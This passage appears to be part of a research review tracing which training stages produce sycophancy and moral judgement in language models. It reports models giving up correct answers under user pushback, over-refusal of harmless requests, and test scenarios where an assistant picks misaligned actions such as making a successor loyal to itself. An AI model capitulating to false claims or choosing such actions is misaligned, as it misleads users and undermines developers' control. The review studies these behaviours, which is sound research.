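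These rates are hard to reconcile with those of Yao and colleagues, whose base models flipped more often than their assistants. One possible reason is that some of the seven cues suit an assistant better than a base model. For example, the released OLMo 2 assistant followed a false record of its own earlier answer about 99% of the time. The prompt format may also matter, since Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as the assistants. However, Yao and colleagues also ran base models inside the chat template, with "Answer:" filled in at the end, and found that the template made little difference. Running both sets of prompts on the same base model would help explain the discrepancy.

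The evidence from activations is more consistent than the evidence from flip rates. Gupta and colleagues trained probes on base models to predict which questions would make the assistant flip. The AUROC was 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the average was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. Base models' activations therefore reflect a user's suggestion, even in a test where it rarely changes the models' answers.

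### Dropping an answer when the user objects

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues let the model answer first and then replied as the user in one of two ways. One reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", included no reason or alternative answer. The other was the familiar "I think the answer is B".

| User's reply | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bare objection | Dropped at most 20% of correct answers at any level of firmness, except for Qwen 2.5's less firm answers | Released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and 6 to 52% of their firmest |
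| Names a wrong answer | Mistral kept its firmest answers, while Llama 3.1 switched on about half of its answers at every level of firmness | Switched on 61 to 100% of answers overall |

The same sentence placed before the question had flipped only 12 to 52% of the post-trained models' answers. In conversation, OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. This no longer looks like weighing evidence, because a firm answer should take more evidence to overturn than a loose one. Yao and colleagues call it compliance. Qwen 2.5 Instruct changed nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, so post-training doesn't have to produce this kind of compliance.

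The models already capitulated to the bare objection after SFT. Tülu 3 capitulated most often at the SFT checkpoint, and DPO lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final stage. The team could not measure the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection, so the comparison with base models includes only three of them.

Yao and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, which they found in every base model they tested. The other is giving in to the user in conversation, which they say arises in post-training. They use this distinction to explain much of the early disagreement, since Perez and colleagues had measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt. The distinction doesn't explain why nostalgebraist got a different result when running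 the same kind of test on other base models.

### Three benchmarks at every stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses three published benchmarks to track sycophancy in SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. Perez and colleagues' opinion test describes a user with views on politics, philosophy or language research and asks the model to choose a side. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as reassuring the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful assumption. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

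| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
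| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT score is at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four rows are for Olmo 3, so the effect may depend more on the training recipe than on preference training itself.

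In some cases, the 92% figure understates the effect of preference training. Compared with the 50% that a model would score on the opinion test by siding with the user half the time, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points higher after SFT and 42 points higher after DPO. Measured from that baseline, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the DPO checkpoint's deference, rather than 92%. Of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 gained between the base model and DPO, SFT contributed 64% and preference training the other 36%.

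Olmo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came in its final stage, reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, which added 11.7 points, more than SFT and DPO together. A comparison that stopped at preference training would have left out this increase.

ELEPHANT shows the clearest jump at SFT, but its scores for base models are uncertain. When people asked for advice, the Olmo 3 base model reassured them in 26.4% of its answers and the SFT model in 83.9%. Only 36% of the base model's answers were coherent, and counting only those raised its figure to 47.1%. The increase is large either way, at 37 to 58 points. A model can reassure someone without saying anything false, so this benchmark bears less directly on truth than SycEval does.

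On SycEval, SFT seems to have reduced capitulation in two of the three families. The apparent reduction in the third, SmolLM3, came from midtraining, which lowered the score to 24.5% before SFT raised it to 53.4%.

### Why base models hold firm in one study and give way in another

The base models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* abandoned 59 to 78% of their correct answers on SycEval, whereas most base models in the study by Yao and colleagues kept their answers after an objection. The two studies applied very different pressure. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer instead of only objecting, and a language model writes each rebuttal in four versions: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a false justification and an invented citation. Half of the rebuttals come before the question, so by Yao and colleagues' distinction they test deference to a claim in the prompt.

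The prompt for base models could also have encouraged them to change their answers. When the rebuttal followed the first answer, the prompt ended with "Revised Answer:". In most documents a revised answer differs from the original, so a base model would tend to predict a different one. Replacing "Revised Answer:" with "Answer:" would show how much the wording matters.

The studies also score answers differently. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities the model assigns to a few answer letters, while SycEval lets the model write freely and uses GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether the result is correct. A small base model that works through a mathematics problem twice may make a mistake the second time regardless of what the user says. Without a condition in which the user says something neutral, SycEval counts that mistake as sycophancy.

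The two studies' results are closer when the user names a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3, changed about half of its answers in conversation when the user said "I think the answer is B." On SycEval, it changed 59%. The questions differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but the studies don't contradict each other on this point. Base models change their answers much less often when the user only expresses doubt than when the user suggests a specific alternative.

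### Scoring the training data

Benchmarks show when sycophancy changes but not which data changed it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tries to trace it to the data with a sycophancy direction inside each model. The team computed the direction as a difference of means between agreeing and disagreeing answers to 450 opinion questions. With *v* as this direction scaled to length 1, the score of a training example is

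score = (average activations on the example − average over all training data) · *v*

A positive score means the example's activations lie further along the sycophancy direction than average. In SmolLM3, SFT and preference data both scored about 0.025. Preference data scored higher than SFT data in Olmo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. The team concludes that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during SFT.

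This conclusion calls for caution. The direction may respond partly to a friendly style, since the highest-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words, such as "glad" and "fun", and many named people. Adding this direction to the activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic in open-ended answers, but barely affected Olmo 3, whose average rating went from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100. Strong steering also made models say "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was "Disagree".

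Counting examples also doesn't measure the difference between preferred and rejected answers, which DPO trains on. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones, so preference training could strengthen sycophancy even where the data's average score was ordinary. The team acknowledges that its scores don't establish a cause.

### How neutral preference pairs can teach capitulation

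*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* provides causal evidence by changing the preference data and retraining. The team asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 kinds of objection, such as "That's wrong! Try again." Olmo 3 7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the final stage left the rate about the same.

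Very few examples in the preference data resemble this situation. Only 11 conversations (0.004%) contain a factual correction by the user, and the assistant doesn't give in to a false claim in any of them. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is

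*r*(*y*) = log[P(*y* from the large model) / P(*y* from the small model)]

DPO therefore teaches the student whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, including habits that don't appear in the pairs. In the team's test, the large model gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the small one. The team trained 15 students on pairs written by different models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving up correct answers accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

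A student trained to prefer the large model's answers capitulated 35% of the time, while one trained with the labels reversed, to prefer the small model's answers, capitulated 0.6% of the time. Both students saw the same text, so the direction of the preference caused the difference. The large model's sycophancy may not be the only reason, because that model also writes better answers and differs from the small one in many other ways. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which supports the idea that the contrast between the answers matters.

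DPO doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3, whose official preference pairs come from many models, capitulation fell slightly during DPO. When the researchers rewrote the answers with the two Qwen3 models and trained on those instead, capitulation more than doubled. Yao and colleagues also found that capitulation under pushback fell between the official SFT and DPO checkpoints, as did *Don't Blame The Preferences*, so the fall is unlikely to depend on one team's prompts.

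### Yielding across 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. To give every checkpoint the same starting point, they wrote the assistant's first answer themselves. The main set of items consists of 240 short stories about something the narrator did, and the planted answer calls the act wrong or acceptable. The user then disagrees, or makes a neutral remark about looking at the question again, and the model gives a second verdict. They ran every story with both planted answers and defined

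capitulation = P(change after the user disagrees) − P(change after the neutral remark)

At the end of its main pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the planted answer 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Disagreement raised the rate by 24 points, to about 70%, all of which would have looked like sycophancy without the neutral condition for comparison.

In Olmo 3, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when its training data began to include instructions with answers. In Apertus 8B, it was 0.10 in the base model and rose to 0.27 at supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon, another open family, already capitulated at the first testable pretraining checkpoint. In most lineages, the behaviour was present before post-training, which changed its strength by a median of 0.11, upward in some models and downward in others.

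This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that capitulation arises in post-training. Part of the reason may be that the model often wouldn't have chosen the planted answer itself, so changing it can be a correction. The choice of base models also matters, because Yao and colleagues could measure conversation only in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, not in Olmo 3, where Huang and Cai found the midtraining jump. If instructions with answers can teach capitulation, it will appear at whatever stage developers first add them, even if the resulting model is still called a base model. But midtraining also changes other data, so the jump alone doesn't prove that the instructions caused it.

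Huang and Cai also asked which items a model yields on, and here post-training had a much clearer effect. They predicted the effect of disagreement on each item in the released model, using an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the effect of pressure on that checkpoint and measured

improvement = 1 − (squared error with the pressure data / squared error without it)

The median improvement for base models was 0.03, equivalent to the squared error falling from 100 to 97. For the released Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, on the full set of pressure lines, their own DPO checkpoints gave improvements of 0.78 to 0.97 and their SFT checkpoints 0.39 to 0.89. Models that other developers had trained from the same base gave much smaller improvements. Two assistants can therefore start from the same weights and give in equally often, but on different questions.

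The DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 70B could help predict which items the released model would be most sensitive to pressure on. Of the items in the checkpoint's most sensitive fifth, 90% were also in the released model's most sensitive fifth. The overlap was 50% for an assistant that another developer had trained from the same base, and would be 20% by chance. The general pattern was the same for a set of factual claims as for the stories.

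### A sycophantic character early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for sycophancy inside Olmo 3 7B long before it could act as an assistant. They had 17 pretraining checkpoints continue text about a character called Alex, who had either a trait such as sycophancy or its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for each trait. They first found usable directions after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed sooner.

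Adding one of these early directions to the finished Olmo 3 assistant made it more sycophantic, so post-training did not have to create a representation of sycophancy from nothing. This fits the persona account of pretraining. The direction did change during pretraining, though, and its earliest versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one.

The experiment doesn't show that the early model was sycophantic. A model has to represent flatterers to predict what a flatterer in a novel will say, and it can do this without flattering anyone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that the direction had less effect on the assistant after DPO, although DPO more than doubled how often the same model gave up correct answers. The two results are compatible if the direction mainly represents an openly sycophantic manner and giving up an answer after an objection depends on something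 else.

### What remains of the claim about human preferences

Base models already give weight to a user's claim. In several lineages, capitulation in conversation appears at SFT or in midtraining, before any training on preference pairs, and Tülu 3's preference training slightly reduced it. These results don't fit the strong version of the claim, that models defer to users because people rewarded them for it.

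A weaker version of the claim is well supported, namely that preference training can make a model more sycophantic. The label reversal in Olmo 3 shows this directly, and Shapira and colleagues' formal result describes when a reward that favours agreement will have this effect. But people did not choose the preferred answers in the Olmo 3 experiment, and models also supplied most of the labels for Tülu 3. These studies show what preference training does in current open recipes but provide almost no evidence about what human preferences do.

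These results also don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Human labels somewhat favour agreement with the user, even if much of that comes from users who are right, and this influence could reach a new model through SFT answers that preference-trained assistants wrote. *Don't Blame The Preferences* did find that one collection of human preferences scored lower on its sycophancy direction than the SFT or preference data of all three families. The team calls this a preliminary check, and it has the same weaknesses as the other scores.

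A better test would start from a pretraining checkpoint that had not been trained on instructions and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. Researchers could then train two copies on the same human comparisons, but for one copy reverse every choice that favored agreement with a false claim. If the copy trained on the original choices gave up more correct answers at equal firmness, the human preference for agreement would be the cause. Probing both copies for the correct answer would show whether that preference had also changed what the model represents as true.

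## Whether judgements of moral right and wrong have the same origin

Predicting text can teach a model which sources are reliable, but this works best when careful writers agree with one another. They agree that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon but disagree about abortion and immigration, so there is no shared answer for a model to learn on those subjects. Developers also want a model to get the facts right, whatever the facts are, but they decide for themselves which values it should have. Post-training might therefore matter more for moral judgements than for factual ones.

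"Moral judgement" can mean recognizing that people would call an act wrong, choosing the better of two acts, or refusing to help with a harmful request. A model may correctly predict that a novel's characters will condemn a poisoner and still tell a user how to poison someone.

### Moral directions without preference training

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) found a moral direction in BERT, a model that predates chat assistants and learned mainly by filling in missing words. A phrase's position along this direction gave a score for how right or wrong the action it described was. Nobody had trained BERT on preferences, so ordinary text was enough to produce the direction. They call these norms "biases" because they reflect what a society approves of, much like Burns's "what a human would say is true".

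Such signals appear very early in training. Reblitz-Richardson found that probes on OLMo 2 1B checkpoints could separate sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", within 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A probe can do this by learning which words are loaded, so Reblitz-Richardson added 200 pairs in which milder words change the moral meaning, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. Probes began to separate these at around step 5,000, after roughly half a percent of the model's pretraining.

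The 200 pairs came in four types, and probes trained on three types also worked on the fourth, which shared almost none of the key words, so the probes had learned more than a word list. But many pairs also differ in how pleasant their two members are (in one pair, a sister ends up "safe" in one member and "hurt" in the other). Probes for positive and negative sentiment worked by step 2,000, so the moral probes may partly track sentiment.

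In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for finer distinctions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they computed a direction as the difference of means between scenarios that involve it and scenarios that involve something else. All five concerns were separable in all seven base models, but the threshold for separability was an AUROC of only 0.55, barely above guessing. Yu and colleagues conclude that this structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training changes parts of it. However, their directions separate moral concerns from each other, not right from wrong.

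Alizadeh and colleagues' label-free search did well on everyday moral judgements, which is better evidence that base models can judge right and wrong. Ying and colleagues' probes transferred between ethical and factual statements, though mainly in a chat model, which is some evidence that moral and factual judgements share a representation.

### Whether feedback improves recognition

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues found that moral recognition was the only one of five aspects of trustworthiness that clearly improved with post-training on HH-RLHF. They described 983 wrong acts, such as squinting at another student's exam, and asked four models whether each was morally wrong. On average, the share of acts that the models failed to recognize as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after reinforcement learning and to 40.3% after DPO. SFT produced the first part of the improvement, and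 preference training added the rest.

The test has a serious flaw, since every act in it was wrong and "Yes" was always the correct answer. A model that ignored the act and said "Yes" 43% of the time before training and 62% afterwards would have improved just as much. The same models did become much more likely to say "Yes" in another yes-or-no test by Li and colleagues, where their agreement with stereotypes about groups of people rose from under 40% to over 80%. Adding acceptable acts to the test would show how much of the improvement was real.

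Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, avoid the model's answers altogether. They adapt contrast-consistent search to pairs of statements in which one is harmful and the other safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". With "Yes" or "No" added to each statement, the probe gives four probabilities: *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ for the safe statement, and *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ for the harmful one. Two measures then show whether the probe treats the statements as opposites:

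Contradiction Index = *s*⁺*h*⁺ + *s*⁻*h*⁻

Polar Consistency = ½[(*s*⁺ − *h*⁻)² + (*s*⁻ − *h*⁺)²] × sign(*s*⁺ − *h*⁺) × sign(*h*⁻ − *s*⁻)

The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar Consistency is close to zero when the probe rejects one statement as strongly as it accepts the other. It is negative when the preferred statement changes with the "Yes" or "No" at the end.

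| What the probe does | *s*⁺ | *s*⁻ | *h*⁺ | *h*⁻ | Contradiction Index | Polar Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| Accepts only the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The researchers tested 16 models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma. Probes on the fine-tuned models separated harmful from safe statements more accurately, with less contradiction and less variation between layers. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the two measures by about 0.3 on average, while rewording the pairs changed them by less than 0.1, so the probes responded to negation.

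This suggests that post-training sharpens a signal, but it is weak evidence about morality specifically. Many of the harmful statements are also factually false, so a probe for truth would separate them too. The first two rows of the table have almost the same scores, so the measures can't show which side a model favours. The fine-tuned group also includes a version of Llama made to detect harmful content, which was presumably trained on labels for this distinction.

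### Which stage sets the values a model expresses

Researchers can track which side a model takes on contested questions, even though these have no correct answer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics throughout post-training. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

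The choice of SFT data had a large effect. On immigration, fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 1 point and of a supportive stance by 15. Each model moved toward the most common stance in its data, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach values. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in that dataset, so human feedback on GPT-3.5 may have influenced the models fine-tuned on WildChat.

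They conclude that later preference training changes values very little. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supportive stance, in percentage points. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning method in RLHF, and SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting version.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
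| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The description "very little" fits some of these figures but not all. On immigration, SimPO raised support by more than SFT on Alpaca did. DPO hardly changed support on two of the three topics, but it lowered neutrality by 10 to 13 points on all three.

Where preference training had little effect, the data seem to be the main reason. The preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly differ in style and express similar values. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way, as the formula for preference training predicts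 when the starting model rarely gives the preferred answer.

A similar result holds for much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The two versions of each model behaved similarly in moral dilemmas about AI and in how often they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, so the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, changed these behaviours little. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, and the researchers warn against assuming that other model families behave the same way.

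### Changing what a model reads in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining directly by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. Their test describes a situation to an "AI assistant" and offers it two actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The team also generated news articles, science fiction and other documents about AI systems in situations like these, which made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models. The figures show how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

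| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which used about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. So a value learned in pretraining can persist through this much post-training. However, each model was trained only once, and the safety examples in post-training mostly covered misuse by people, not the behaviour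 in the test.

After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, the model learned to recognize misalignment from the documents, and post-training determined how that affected its actions.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained the model on 340 million tokens of them after pretraining and then trained it to reason, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on documents about aligned AI still did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst, but the gaps were smaller. They mostly disappeared in tests of ordinary chat and of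 agents carrying out tasks. In the chat tests, models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the model trained on neither, which again suggests that the documents taught the models about the topic more than they gave them a disposition.

Concern for animals faded even sooner. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that presented such concern as normal good practice. The model then scored 76.8% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40.4% after training on a similar number of questions and answers about animals. (The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens to learn from.) After instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the values faded because they were added after instruction tuning,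 whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models. But SFT also greatly reduced the effect in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which started from a base model.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had a language model write short first-person moral reflections, based on a written set of values, and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters trained on these reflections throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another only at the end. After identical SFT, the first model chose the risky action in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than a model without reflections, while the second showed no improvement. The first model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the models without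 early reflections ranked learning and creativity highest.

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices in 15.2% of cases when the documents were added late and 13.2% when they were added throughout. The two studies' results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents described the same kinds of situation as their test questions, while Minder and colleagues' reflections didn't target the dilemmas. OpenAI also added its documents late, and their effect was clearest on questions close to the documents.

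Early exposure wasn't enough by itself, however. Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when the SFT stage used the datasets' original answers instead of answers written in the same voice and with the same values as the reflections. A smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens improved by only about 2 points. The team didn't test whether the values survive preference training or reinforcement learning.

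In all of these experiments except the one that removed text, the values came from developers, through documents that language models wrote. The experiments show that developers can teach values during pretraining, but not that ordinary human writing teaches those values.

### Recognizing a wrong and refusing to help

Minder and colleagues also separated values from refusals. When they removed the refusal direction from their models' activations, the models stopped resisting harmful requests. The models that had read reflections throughout pretraining still did better than the others on the moral dilemmas, although by less than before. Further training on chemistry texts raised compliance with one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, but the models that had read reflections kept their lead on values.

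How often a model refuses harmless requests also depends on fine-tuning. SafeLM, another team's model pretrained partly on examples of refusal, refused 33.2% of them. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned its base model on their own data instead, it refused 17.3%.

For acts that nearly everyone condemns, the two training stages therefore seem to play much the same roles for morals as for facts. Pretraining is enough for a model to recognize that an act is wrong, and post-training has more influence on how the model responds. Pressure from users also seems to affect moral and factual answers similarly, since Huang and Cai found the same general pattern of giving in for moral stories and factual claims. The evidence on morals is weaker because moral probes can pick up sentiment or factual errors, and most of these tests use multiple-choice questions rather than real decisions.

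Contested values differ from popular myths, where one answer is correct and a model can represent it even while repeating the myth. On a topic like immigration, pretraining supplies the arguments on every side, and Mahbub and colleagues showed that a base model can predict the opinions of particular groups when the prompt names them. Minder and colleagues argue that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining, but this hardly limits developers because the pretraining text already contains most of the values people hold. An assistant's default stance on these questions comes largely from its fine-tuning examples, and preference labels can change it when the two answers being compared clearly disagree.
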